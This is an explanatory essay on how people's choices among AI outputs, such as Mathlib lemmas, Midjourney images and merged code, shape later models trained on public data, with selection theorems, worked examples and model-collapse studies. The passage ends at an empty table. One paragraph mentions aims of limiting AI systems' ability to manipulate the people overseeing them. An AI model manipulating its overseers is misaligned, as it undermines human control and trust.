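# How human choices among AI outputs reach later models through public training data

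## How an adopted AI output becomes training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, get most of their knowledge from a *corpus*, a very large collection of text, code, proofs or other data that developers train them on. People once wrote nearly everything in these collections. Earlier AI models now supply a growing part, much of it because somebody looked at a model's output and decided to keep it. For example, a programmer commits a suggested function, a mathematician sends a generated proof to a shared library, or an artist posts one of four generated images.

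An *adoption* is a person's or project's decision to keep an AI output and make it public, for example by committing, merging or publishing it. A *later model* is one that trains on a corpus containing adopted outputs, without access to the decisions that put them there. Whether such a model learns anything about what the people who adopted the outputs wanted is disputed, and depends a good deal on how much of the decision reaches the corpus.

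Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, by far the larger, the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text in a passage from the corpus, and a program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text that was common in the corpus. The procedure does not depend on who wrote a passage or why somebody kept it. In *fine-tuning*, which comes afterwards and uses far less data, developers continue training the model on examples they have chosen for a purpose or on people's judgements of its answers.

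### A small lemma in Lean

Mathematics is an easy case to follow because its records are unusually good. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A user writes a statement and then a proof, and the file compiles only if every step of the proof follows by the rules of logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reserves the term "formal proof" for a proof that has passed an exhaustive check of this kind.

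Lean checks that the proof is correct, but it checks the statement being proved only for whether it makes sense. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false statement compiles, though no proof of it would. Compiling also doesn't show that a true statement is worth having.

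The main community library of mathematics in Lean is Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code in October 2026 by Hales's count. It still lacks many small facts that mathematicians use without comment. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MathlibLemma*, call these folklore lemmas and built a system in which AI models look for them and prove them. One of their finds concerns the Grönwall bound. Suppose a quantity starts at no more than $\delta$, and its rate of growth never exceeds $K$ times its present size plus $\varepsilon$. Then at time $x$ it cannot be larger than

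$$\delta e^{Kx} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\left(e^{Kx} - 1\right),$$

or $\delta + \varepsilon x$ if $K$ is zero. The lemma, whose Lean name is `gronwallBound_mono`, says that this ceiling never comes down as time passes, provided that $\delta$, $K$ and $\varepsilon$ are not negative. The proof takes six lines. Nobody would write a paper about it, but anyone who needs the fact and can't find it in the library has to unfold the formula and prove it again.

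### From proposal to training

OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 received the full text of one Mathlib file at a time and a request for at least 100 lemmas that the file should have contained but did not. It proposed 9,148 lemmas across 109 files. At this proposal stage, the record still includes the request, the plan the model sketched before its list, and all the candidates, both weak and good. Liu and colleagues note that the collection partly reflects what GPT-5.1 treats as a folklore lemma. Selection cannot add a lemma that the model never proposed.

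**Selection.** A *gate* is any rule, human or automatic, for accepting or rejecting an output. A proposal had to pass six gates to enter Mathlib, and software ran most of them.

| Gate | Who or what decided | Lemmas left |
|---|---|---|
| The statement looks mathematically correct | GPT-5.1 | 6,150 |
| The statement compiles | Lean, with GPT-5.1 repairing errors | 4,317 |
| A standard proof-search tool cannot prove it at once | The tool | 4,028 |
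| A proof compiles, without gaps or smuggled assumptions | Lean and a text filter, on proofs by several models | 1,506 |
| The lemma is worth submitting | The researchers | 6 |
| The lemma belongs in Mathlib | Mathlib's maintainers | 3 |

Failing one of these gates is often weak evidence that an output is bad. The researchers rechecked 53 candidates that GPT-5.1 had judged wrong and found that 46% were valid. They also held back 1,500 proofs only because a bulk submission would have overloaded Mathlib's volunteers.

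The final selection happens through a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared code repository. The contributor opens a public page with the new code, where automatic tests run and other people comment. Somebody with the authority then either *merges* the change, which makes it part of the repository, or closes the request. Anyone may review a Mathlib pull request, but a maintainer makes the final decision. There were about 30 maintainers when *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) described the process. Lean has already checked correctness, so reviewers look at things such as generality, naming and fit with the rest of the library. Liu and colleagues tidied the names and proof style of their six lemmas before submitting them. Maintainers merged three, including the one about the Grönwall bound, and rejected one because the library already covered it. The researchers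 ran out of time and dropped the other two. A reader of Mathlib alone could not tell which of the three missing lemmas was rejected and which were dropped.

**Publication.** Mathlib "squashes" each pull request when merging it, combining all its successive versions into a single change. According to Mathlib's contributor guide, the intermediate history then remains only in the pull request, whose page also shows the "LLM-generated" label if there is one. Some contributors also name the AI tool as a co-author in the commit, the entry in the repository's history, a practice that users of Lean Zulip, the community's chat server, have recommended to each other.

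Mathlib's documentation page, *Grönwall's inequality*, gives only the lemma's conditions, its conclusion and one sentence of description. In the researchers' paper that sentence is "The Gronwall bound is monotone in time," but in the library it is now "The Grönwall bound is monotone with respect to the time variable x." Someone, presumably a reviewer or one of the researchers, preferred the longer wording. A reader of the page cannot tell who made that choice or why, or that an AI proposed the lemma.

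Not all published outputs go through a review as demanding as Mathlib's. Liu and colleagues also put all 1,506 proofs in their own public repository. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts at once. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) objected in *The Industrialization of Noise* that posting a result is different from submitting it to the community that vets and absorbs mathematics. Both releases are adoptions by the definition above, since people chose to publish them, but a single decision about 722 papers can't reflect much judgement about any one of them.

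**Collection.** Next, a corpus builder, the group that assembles training data, copies what is public. A builder who takes only Mathlib's current files gets the Grönwall lemma, its proof and its description, but not the discussion. A builder who also collects the pull requests recovers much of what those files leave out. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) assembled 15,895 versions of code from Mathlib's closed pull requests, all of which had passed the automatic build, and labelled 11,409 as accepted and 4,486 as later revised or never merged. Rejected versions are therefore also public and easy to get.

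The lemma takes up a few hundred characters in the later model's vast training corpus. Pretraining slightly raises the probability of that statement, style of proof and way of naming things. The file contains no record of whether the lemma is an AI output that passed six selection steps or something a person wrote unaided.

Researchers describe what the choices had in common with a *reward function*, which gives each output $x$ a number $r(x)$ for how much the people choosing like it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) does this for image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four images per request. The user asks for a larger version of one, and JourneyDB, a public dataset, keeps only the enlarged images. The paper assumes that an image with a higher $r$ is more likely to be chosen, and analyzes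 what happens when the next generator trains on the chosen images without receiving $r$ or the rejected images. A reward function is harder to define for the Grönwall lemma, which had no fixed set of three rivals. The model, proof checker, research team and maintainer that let it through did not all apply the same criteria, so it is not obvious whose preferences $r$ would represent.

### How this differs from ratings and accept buttons

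Companies also collect people's reactions directly. A chatbot user clicks a thumbs up or down, or picks the better of two answers. A programmer accepts the code an assistant suggests, or ignores it and keeps typing. The company privately logs the request, the answer, any alternative and the reaction. Companies often use this data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they fit a reward function to people's comparisons and then train the model to produce outputs that score well on it.

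When people publish AI outputs they have adopted, any developer can train on them, including rivals of the company whose model wrote them. This public record consists mostly of successes. A thumbs-down rating provides data about a rejected output, but a function that a programmer deletes before committing usually leaves no record. The public record also combines the preferences of many people. Over 700 contributors have shaped Mathlib, and the text of a theorem usually doesn't show whose preferences it reflects.

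Someone who clicks thumbs up is giving an opinion of the answer, while a maintainer who merges a model's lemma is deciding what the library should contain, and any approval of the model's work is incidental.

The two routes can overlap. Xie and colleagues propose training reward models on Mathlib's merge outcomes, which would turn a public record back into something like direct feedback. But someone would have to deliberately gather the rejected versions, whereas a later model in the sense used here is trained only on what ordinary data collection happened to include.

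### What the delay does

A rating can feed into the next update of the same model, but an adopted output usually reaches a model at least a generation later than the one that wrote it. It must first go through review, then someone must collect it in a corpus, and then a developer must train on that corpus. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so any models that train on the Grönwall lemma will be its successors or their competitors.

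The choice does not change between adoption and training. It reflects what a maintainer thought the library needed on one day, given its contents and the available options. Mathlib's move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 between 2021 and 2023 shows how outdated such choices can become. Lean 4 was in practice a different language with no backwards compatibility, and Baanen and colleagues put the main effort at about a million lines in ten months. A corpus from early 2022 would have contained years of approved contributions in Lean 3, so a model trained on it in 2023 would have learned what maintainers accepted before the move.

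The rules for accepting contributions also change. In *policy proposal*, a September 2025 thread on the community's chat server, Rothgang (2025) suggested that contributors should disclose AI use, because reviewers look for different mistakes in AI-written code. Mathlib now asks contributors to explain in the pull request which tools they used and how. It may therefore have accepted two neighbouring lemmas under different rules, with nothing in the file to show it.

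An old acceptance also becomes weaker evidence of quality as models improve. A reviewer who accepted a clumsy proof in 2025, when no model offered a better one, might reject it two years later. The later model's training data includes the acceptance but not the alternatives the reviewer had at the time.

Delay has some benefit because maintainers constantly rework old code. A later copy of the library includes corrections that an earlier copy lacks, and some bad adoptions will have been found and removed. This only helps where maintainers still correct the material, as Mathlib's do, and not in an abandoned repository.

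### Three views and four questions

On one view, people keep the outputs they like, the corpus tilts towards those outputs, and later models trained on it learn the same preferences. Adoption then works as a slow form of feedback, even if nobody ever states or labels a preference.

Another view is that the loop mostly passes on the models' own habits, because people can choose only among the outputs models propose and often check little beyond whether an output works. Earlier models' phrasing, favourite constructions and blind spots would then accumulate, with human choices changing them only slightly.

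The view that adoption is a leak starts from proposals to build capable AI systems with little or no *human model*, meaning whatever a system has learned about human beliefs, wants and behaviour. The aim is to make these systems less able to manipulate the people in charge of them. Even a corpus of code or proofs, which looks impersonal enough to train them on, contains adopted outputs that are there because of what somebody wanted.

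The leak view can be right only if the preference view is at least partly right, since a signal too weak to teach anything is also too weak to worry about. The two views differ on whether the signal is welcome, and the habits view differs from both on how large it is.

How much human choice reaches later models through adopted outputs depends mostly on four things. The first is how much human judgement goes into an adoption. A maintainer who reads every line exercises far more than a company that posts 722 manuscripts in a day, and the habits view gains support if typical adoptions resemble the bulk release. The second is what human choice adds once automatic checks have passed. If reviewers approved everything that compiled, the surviving outputs would carry information about logic and very little about people. The third is which adopted outputs get into training sets, and the fourth is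 whether any of the surrounding record comes with them. A dataset builder who filters out AI-written material weakens the signal from human choices, and one who keeps the review discussions strengthens it, perhaps greatly.

A later model that sees only the adopted outputs may be unable to infer why a maintainer kept a particular lemma, even if the maintainer chose carefully, because many different reward functions could have led to the same choice.

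## The view that human selection teaches later models what people prefer

By imitating a collection in which the kinds of lemmas that maintainers keep are more common than they were among the earlier model's proposals, a later model can learn to write more of them without working out why maintainers keep them. The preference view rests on this. Ferbach and colleagues formalized the idea in theorems that are still the strongest argument for the view. They concluded that a growing share of selected AI output on the web "automatically optimizes preferences for future trained large models".

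### Four images and one enlargement

Their example is Midjourney, which gives users a menu of four images. By their account, only the images that users enlarge enter JourneyDB. In 2023 those users worked mostly in a public channel on the chat service Discord. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) built JourneyDB by downloading the channel's history with an ordinary Discord crawler. They dropped images that started from another picture, removed Midjourney's command settings from the requests, and ended up with 4,692,751 images and the text request for each.

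Other developers have trained on this material. *Ovis-U1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that both interprets and generates images, lists JourneyDB and LAION-5B as sources for its text-to-image training. LAION-5B is a very large collection of images from the web, and the developers used only those with an aesthetic score above 6. *Ming-Lite-Uni* (2025) reports using 5,421,512 Midjourney images, which may or may not have been users' picks. For images, then, one user's click can reach another company's model. The theorems are an attempt to calculate how much that click contributes.

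### From a choice to the next model

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the current model produces the output $x$. The model produces $K$ outputs independently of each other, and a person picks one. With $r(x)$ as the reward of an output, the theorems assume that

$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}.$$

Under this rule, people are equally likely to pick either of two outputs with equal rewards. If one reward exceeds the other by about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), they pick the better output three times in four. They pick the worse output less often as the gap widens.

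The next step is to find how often a particular output $x$ wins. It could sit in any of the $K$ positions, and by symmetry each position contributes the same amount, so the answer is $K$ times the chance that $x$ sits in the first position and wins. It sits there with probability $p(x)$. It then wins with a probability that depends on its $K-1$ rivals, and averaging over everything those rivals might be gives

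$$P(\text{winner is } x) = p(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_{K-1})}}\right].$$

Training pushes a model to match the frequencies in its data. A learner with unlimited capacity and unlimited data, which sees only winners, would match them exactly, so

$$p_{\text{next}}(x) = p(x)\,H(x).$$

$H$ multiplies each output's probability. It is above 1 for outputs that people choose more often than chance and below 1 for those they choose less often. $H$ cannot exceed $K$, so when people choose among four images, no image can become more than four times as common in one round. An output that the current model never produces keeps a probability of zero. The learner never receives $r$, but $r$ affects what the next model produces because $H$ depends on it.

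### A worked example

Take a model that writes in two styles, half the time in each. People see two outputs at a time. If both are in the same style, that style wins automatically, and if the styles differ, the better one wins three times in four. Let $p$ be the better style's share. Two outputs in the better style come up with probability $p^2$ and a mixed pair with probability $2p(1-p)$, so

$$p_{\text{next}} = p^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 2p(1-p) = \frac{p(3-p)}{2}.$$

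The multiplier for the better style is $(3-p)/2$, where $p$ is its current share, so it is 1.25 in the first round. The share rises from 0.50 to 0.625, then 0.742, then 0.838, and passes 0.99 in the eighth round.

In practice nobody trains only on selected outputs. Researchers call the rest *reference data*: material mixed into each round that does not come from the current model's selected outputs, such as text written by people. Suppose that half of every round's training data is reference data that stays at 50/50. Then

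$$p_{\text{next}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p(3-p)}{2} = \frac{1 + 3p - p^2}{4}.$$

The share stops moving when $4p = 1 + 3p - p^2$, or $p^2 + p - 1 = 0$. The positive solution is $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, about 0.618. Selection still moves the model towards what people prefer, but the reference data keeps the share well below 1.

Under the same rule, the model shifts faster when there are more candidates to choose from. Midjourney offers four, and the "unlimited" column shows the limit as the number of candidates, $K$, grows.

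| Round | Two candidates | Four candidates | Unlimited candidates | Two candidates, half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.742 | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.929 | 0.964 | 0.607 |
| Long run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.618 |

### What happens over many rounds

The general result behind the first three columns concerns the average of $e^{r(x)}$ over the model's outputs. Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round raises it by at least an amount proportional to its variance:

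$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{next}}\left[e^{r}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r}\right] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward among the outputs that the first model could produce. A choice between two equally good outputs teaches nothing, so progress depends on how much the candidates differ. In the example, $e^r$ can be 1 for the worse style and 3 for the better one. The starting average is then 2 and the variance is 1. The inequality promises a rise of at least one sixth in the first round, and the actual rise is one quarter.

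The average can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, and every round in which rewards still vary raises it, so the variance must shrink to zero. In the end the model produces only outputs with the top reward, in the same proportions as the first model did. If two styles tie for best, both remain in their original ratio, and everything else disappears, including outputs that people liked only slightly less.

So the long-run result exaggerates what people want, because even a style that wins 51 mixed pairs in 100 ends up with a share of 1. With two candidates, though, its share takes about 110 rounds to rise from 0.50 to 0.90. If a round is a generation of models, the long run matters little in practice for weak preferences, and the first few rows of the table are a better guide than the last.

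The theorems also connect the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training on ratings, which looks for a model with high average reward, minus a penalty for straying from the starting model $p_0$. The size of the penalty depends on a weight $\beta$, and the best solution is proportional to

$$p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

With unlimited candidates, one round of selection multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds the result is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, which matches one run of the standard method with penalty weight $\beta = 1/t$. In the example, three rounds move the odds in favour of the better style from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and then 27:1, as one run of the standard method would with a penalty weight of one third. The equivalence is surprising because the standard method uses rejected answers and an explicit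 reward function, and the loop uses neither. It is exact only with unlimited candidates and no reference data. With two or four candidates, the loop shifts the probabilities in the same direction, but less.

When reference data is mixed in, let $\lambda$ be the amount of selected data per unit of reference data, so that an even split means $\lambda = 1$. If the loop starts from the reference distribution, the average of $e^r$ stays above its starting value in every later round. The guaranteed margin is small, only 1/48 in the worked example, where the average actually rises from 2 to about 2.24. The model's drift is also limited if $\lambda$ is below $1/(K-1)$, because no output ever becomes more than $1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$ times as common as it is in the reference data. With four candidates and 90% reference data, that limit is 1.5.

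The condition on $\lambda$ is demanding, since with four candidates more than three quarters of the training data must be reference data. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves a stronger result with the same threshold. Above it, the loop settles at a single endpoint whatever the starting model. Whether the loop always settles below the threshold is an open question. The half-and-half example is exactly at the threshold, so neither theorem covers it, though the algebra shows that it settles.

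### An experiment with a classifier as the chooser

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They first trained an image generator on the 50,000 training photographs. In each of ten rounds, the generator then produced 50,000 images, the choice rule kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. A separate image classifier, which labels 92.39% of test photographs correctly, supplied the rewards, so no person chose any images.

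In the first run, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane. The average reward rose in every round, and the generator collapsed towards producing only airplanes. The theorem predicts this result, which is unsurprising given the reward.

In the second run, the reward was 15 times the classifier's confidence in the class it rated most likely. This reward favours clear images, whatever their class. But the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so the classes' shares, which started out roughly equal, drifted further apart with each round. Three independent runs gave similar curves. Selecting for one quality introduced a bias towards something else that happened to go with it, and repetition amplified the bias.

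Mixing in real photographs, two for each selected image, largely prevented this. The class shares stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Without real photographs, the measured distance between the generated images and the real ones grew dramatically, which the researchers attributed mostly to the uneven class shares. Precision, a measure of how realistic individual images are, improved in all three runs.

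A similar test by Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It used simulated users whose tastes drift towards what the generator shows them. In each round, the generator made 10,000 images and trained on a selected half. When the users began with a taste for airplanes, the share of airplane images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When 90% of the training data was real photographs, the shares of the different classes stayed close to even.

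These experiments are good evidence that the formula describes what real image generators do, but weak evidence about people, because the researchers wrote the reward function themselves, applied it with perfect consistency, and knew in advance what the generator ought to learn. The case for the preference view therefore depends on how closely real adoption resembles this set-up.

### How real adoption differs

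The formula requires one winner from each set of candidates. JourneyDB has 4,692,751 images but only 1,730,639 distinct requests, or about 2.7 images per request. Some of the extra images will come from people who ran the same request more than once, but others may come from users who enlarged several of the four images, which weakens the signal. If users in the two-style example enlarge their three favourites out of four, the better style's share rises from 0.50 to 0.586 in one round, compared with 0.694 if they pick only one.

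Users may also pick none of the images. *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images* (2024) notes that users "have the option" to enlarge an image, and someone who dislikes all four can try again. The dataset therefore presumably over-represents requests that Midjourney handled well, a form of selection that the formula leaves out.

At the other extreme, if $K$ is 1, the multiplier is 1 for every output, and the next model is the same as the last. $K$ is 1 when a company publishes everything its model wrote, as OpenAI nearly did with its 722 manuscripts. Someone may have discarded weaker drafts beforehand, but the publication itself adds no information about which outputs people prefer.

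Much adoption involves neither a menu nor a bulk release. A programmer accepts or rejects a single suggestion, and a maintainer merges or closes a single pull request. If people accept the output $x$ with probability $a(x)$, the accepted outputs have probabilities proportional to $p(x)\,a(x)$, which is the formula for unlimited candidates with $a(x)$ in place of $e^{r(x)}$. If maintainers received equal numbers of tidy and untidy proofs and merged the tidy ones three times as often, 75% of the merged proofs would be tidy after one round. The preference view can therefore apply without a menu like Midjourney's four images, as long as acceptance rates depend on what people want.

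**Independent candidates.** Real candidates often resemble each other. GPT-5.1 proposed its hundred or so lemmas for each Mathlib file as one list, so each proposal depended on those before it. A chatbot's second draft usually keeps most of the first. Similar candidates give people less to choose between. If the second output copied the first output's style half the time, the better style would reach 0.563 after one round instead of 0.625.

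Besides choosing among outputs, people ask for revisions, rename functions, and rewrite sentences before publishing, as somebody did with the description of the Grönwall lemma. The formula doesn't account for these changes, because an output that the model never produces starts at zero and stays there. The theory therefore probably understates how much human preference reaches later models.

The formula assumes that the next model reproduces the frequencies in its data exactly, but real models have limited capacity and see a finite sample. They also generalize, so a preference that people showed on one kind of request can affect how the model handles others, in ways the formula doesn't describe.

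Dilution is probably a bigger problem than imperfect learning, because adopted AI outputs are a small part of most corpora. If they make up 1% of the training data on some subject, and the other 99% stays at 50/50, the better style in the example settles at 0.501, an effect too small for anyone to notice. But the result depends on the share of adopted outputs within a subject. In a narrow area where they supply most of the new material, the numbers would be much closer to the first column of the table.

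The theorems assume that everyone who chooses has the same reward $r$, and that it stays the same from round to round. But the people who pick images are not a representative sample. The documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of AI images with human ratings, warns that most of its raters came from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. A reward model built on those ratings then helped to select images for LAION-Aesthetics, a widely used subset of LAION-5B. Ferbach and colleagues expect a similar bias in JourneyDB. If they are right, later models learn what this group likes without any information that the group is unusual.

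### People who want different things

Teaching a model what people prefer is harder when they disagree. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with nuanced caveats. A model trained on the average becomes direct and serves the 40% badly.

Suppose that, under the choice rule, each of these two camps picks its own style three times in four when it sees one answer of each kind. A direct answer then wins a mixed pair with probability $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.55$, and the share of direct answers, $p$, grows by $0.1\,p(1-p)$ in each round. Starting from 0.50, the share reaches 0.90 after about 22 rounds. Caveats eventually disappear, even though two people in five prefer them.

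Whether a minority's preferred style survives at all depends partly on how many options the interface shows. With four candidates, the share of direct answers settles at about 90%. With unlimited candidates, it settles at 70%, because people who want caveats can always find an answer that has them, however rare such answers have become. Answers with caveats survive in both cases, but their share is smaller than the 40% of people who prefer them.

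Zhao and colleagues extended the theorems to choosers with differing and noisy preferences. They added a random term to each reward and showed that, without reference data, the loop converges on the outputs with the highest average value of $e^{r}$, where the average includes the random term, so noise alone does not break the result. But they draw the random term separately for each candidate, as if a different person had scored each of the four images, whereas a real person's tastes apply to all the candidates they see. In the example with two camps and unlimited candidates, their assumption would drive caveats to zero, while camps with lasting preferences leave them at 30%. The theorem therefore applies best to choosers whose tastes vary from one candidate to the next, and less to groups that consistently want different things.

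The same paper also found that without reference data the loop is unstable, so a small change in the rewards can produce a completely different endpoint. For example, if two styles are nearly equal, one that wins 51 of every 100 mixed pairs eventually takes over, while one that wins 49 eventually vanishes. With enough reference data, a small change in rewards moves the endpoint only a little. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) identifies a condition that makes selection by outsiders with other aims less of a threat, which is that their rewards correlate positively with those of ordinary users.

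Direct feedback can lose minority tastes just as adoption can. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) examined direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without fitting a separate reward function. When the data contained both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" for the same question, the two partly cancelled out and the majority preference prevailed. During training of two small language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, the margin by which the model favoured the preferred answer grew for majority preferences but stayed negative and kept falling for minority ones. A company that collects feedback directly could record who gave it and train separate models for different groups. A corpus of adopted outputs rarely allows this, because people publish the answer they kept without saying which group they belong to.

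### More than one model

In the theorems, a model trains on people's selections from its own outputs. Ovis-U1's training data instead included JourneyDB images, which came from Midjourney. A model trained on such images learns what another service's users prefer among that service's outputs.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train partly on each other's outputs. More selected data always raises the reward for a single isolated model, but it can lower the reward when there are two. In their main experiment, two image generators started from 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Formulas stood in for the users, favouring warm colours for one generator and cool colours for the other. Each round's training set was half real photographs and half selected images, some of them from the other generator. The researchers then gave the warm generator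 2,000 extra selected images per round, which raised its selected share from 50% to 60%, and compared the results once the models had stopped changing.

The extra images helped the warm generator when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool one, as the earlier theory would predict. Above 30%, they made it worse by the standard of its own users, because more of the selected images reflected the opposite taste. The cool generator's reward fell to near zero or below when at least 40% of its synthetic data came from the warm one.

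The paper also argues that the effect can reverse even when the selected data points roughly the right way. It works through an example with two models, one for text and one for images, in which data that should raise the reward lowers it. This is less convincing, because with the example's numbers, repeated retraining diverges and never reaches the stable point that the calculation describes. A simulation with simple statistical models, in which the researchers varied how strongly the two affected each other, did show a reversal. When the effect was strong, extra selected data for one model reduced the reward of the other. The result of the colour experiment has a simpler cause, conflicting tastes, and is the better guide to what might happen on the web.

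In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and gave one the task of summarizing long articles and the other the task of paraphrasing short texts. Each trained only on data from the other's side, so the summarizer saw only short texts and the paraphraser only long ones. Both improved by their own standards on the kind of text they had trained on, but hardly changed on the kind they were supposed to handle. The setup was extreme, with no real data and very small models, so a larger model might transfer more. But if the result holds more generally, selection mostly teaches preferences about the kinds of material people selected. A model that trains on merged Lean proofs would then learn Lean maintainers' taste in proofs, but not much about what anyone wants from an essay.

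## The view that the loop passes on the models' habits more than human goals

In the selection formula, the next model's probability for an output is the current model's probability $p(x)$ times a multiplier $H(x)$, and people's choices affect only $H$. The current model's habits are all in $p$, including how it names variables, which proof methods it tries first, and which lemmas it never proposes. If a maintainer merges proofs because the library needs the statements, and would have merged them under either of two naming habits, the merged proofs have the same mix of naming habits as the submitted ones, and the next model learns that mix.

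People probably don't choose most features of the outputs they adopt, because nobody can weigh every feature of a 200-line function. This alone would make the loop preserve the models' habits, diluted by whatever people still write themselves. Several lines of research suggest that the loop can also strengthen those habits.

### What repeated copying loses

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define *model collapse* as a process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data. Early on, models lose rare kinds of output. Later, their output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

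The main cause is sampling, which *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains with a die. A fair die has about a 16% chance of never landing on 2 in ten rolls. If that happened, a new die made to match those rolls would never land on 2, and neither would any later copy.

Anything rare in a model's output can be lost in the same way. If a construction appears in one output in 1,000 and the next model trains on 1,000 outputs, there is a 37% chance that the training data doesn't contain it. Shumailov and colleagues showed that if every generation trains on a sample of the same size and copies it perfectly, the process ends with one output repeated forever. Each output's chance of surviving equals its probability in the original data, so common outputs are more likely to survive, whether or not people prefer them.

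Chance can also outweigh a weak preference. In the earlier example with two camps, where 60% of people prefer direct answers, selection raises the share of direct answers from 50% to 52.5% in one round. If the next model trains on only 100 selected answers, chance typically moves the share by 5 points in either direction. With 10,000 answers, chance moves it by only half a point, which is less than the effect of the preference. So chance would mostly hide preferences about narrow subjects, where people adopt few outputs per generation.

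Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. The tuned model read each block of 64 word fragments and predicted the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34, but it was 20 to 28 points higher when models trained on generated text instead. Given a passage about church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history. By generation five, the text was about something available in more than 100 languages.

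The experiment probably exaggerates the narrowing. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so avoids unusual ones from the start. Keeping a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data left only minor damage.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected more generally that many collapse studies discarded the old data in every round, whereas web corpora mostly grow. The group trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Test error rose with every generation when each generation's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

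A calculation with simple linear models explains the difference. Each generation adds some sampling error. If its data replaces everything earlier, these errors add up at full size, and after $n$ generations the total is proportional to $n$. If data accumulates, generation $i$ supplies only one part in $i$ of the training set, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to one part in $i^2$. The total is then proportional to

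$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots,$$

which never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are.

Accumulation did not prevent every loss. The same researchers' face generators slowly got worse even though all the real photographs stayed in the training set. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but lost details like glasses and accessories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that the final model in such a sequence can be worse than one trained only on real data.

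A growing web therefore makes it unlikely that models will end up producing gibberish, but they could still plausibly lose rare features gradually, and that loss is what matters for the habits view. One project's unusual conventions are rare in a corpus, as glasses were among the faces. A later model would lose those conventions before it lost anything that earlier models do all the time.

### Models that review their own code

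None of these experiments had a gate between one generation and the next. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, added one. The earlier formula for accepting or rejecting single outputs applies, with $a(x)$ as the probability that the gate accepts the program $x$. Written out in full, the accepted programs have probabilities

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,a(x')},$$

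where the sum runs over every program that the model might write for the same task.

The researchers used four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs, a gate selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. They compared five policies:

- With no review, everything went into the training set.
- The compile gate accepted any program that Python could compile.
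- The quality gate required at least 50 tokens and not too much repetition.
- In the first kind of self-review, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the quarter to which it gave the highest probability, that is, those with the lowest perplexity.
- In the second kind, the model compared the probabilities it gave to the labels "good" and "bad" for each program, and kept the top quarter.

Song and colleagues call the compile and quality gates "human-style", but no person reviewed any code. The gates resemble human review only in that their rule stays the same when the model changes.

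The scores below are the percentages of problems solved on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python tasks with automatic tests. For each model, the last two columns show the scores for the fixed check and for the kind of self-review that did best on HumanEval+ after five rounds.

| Model | Before | No review | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
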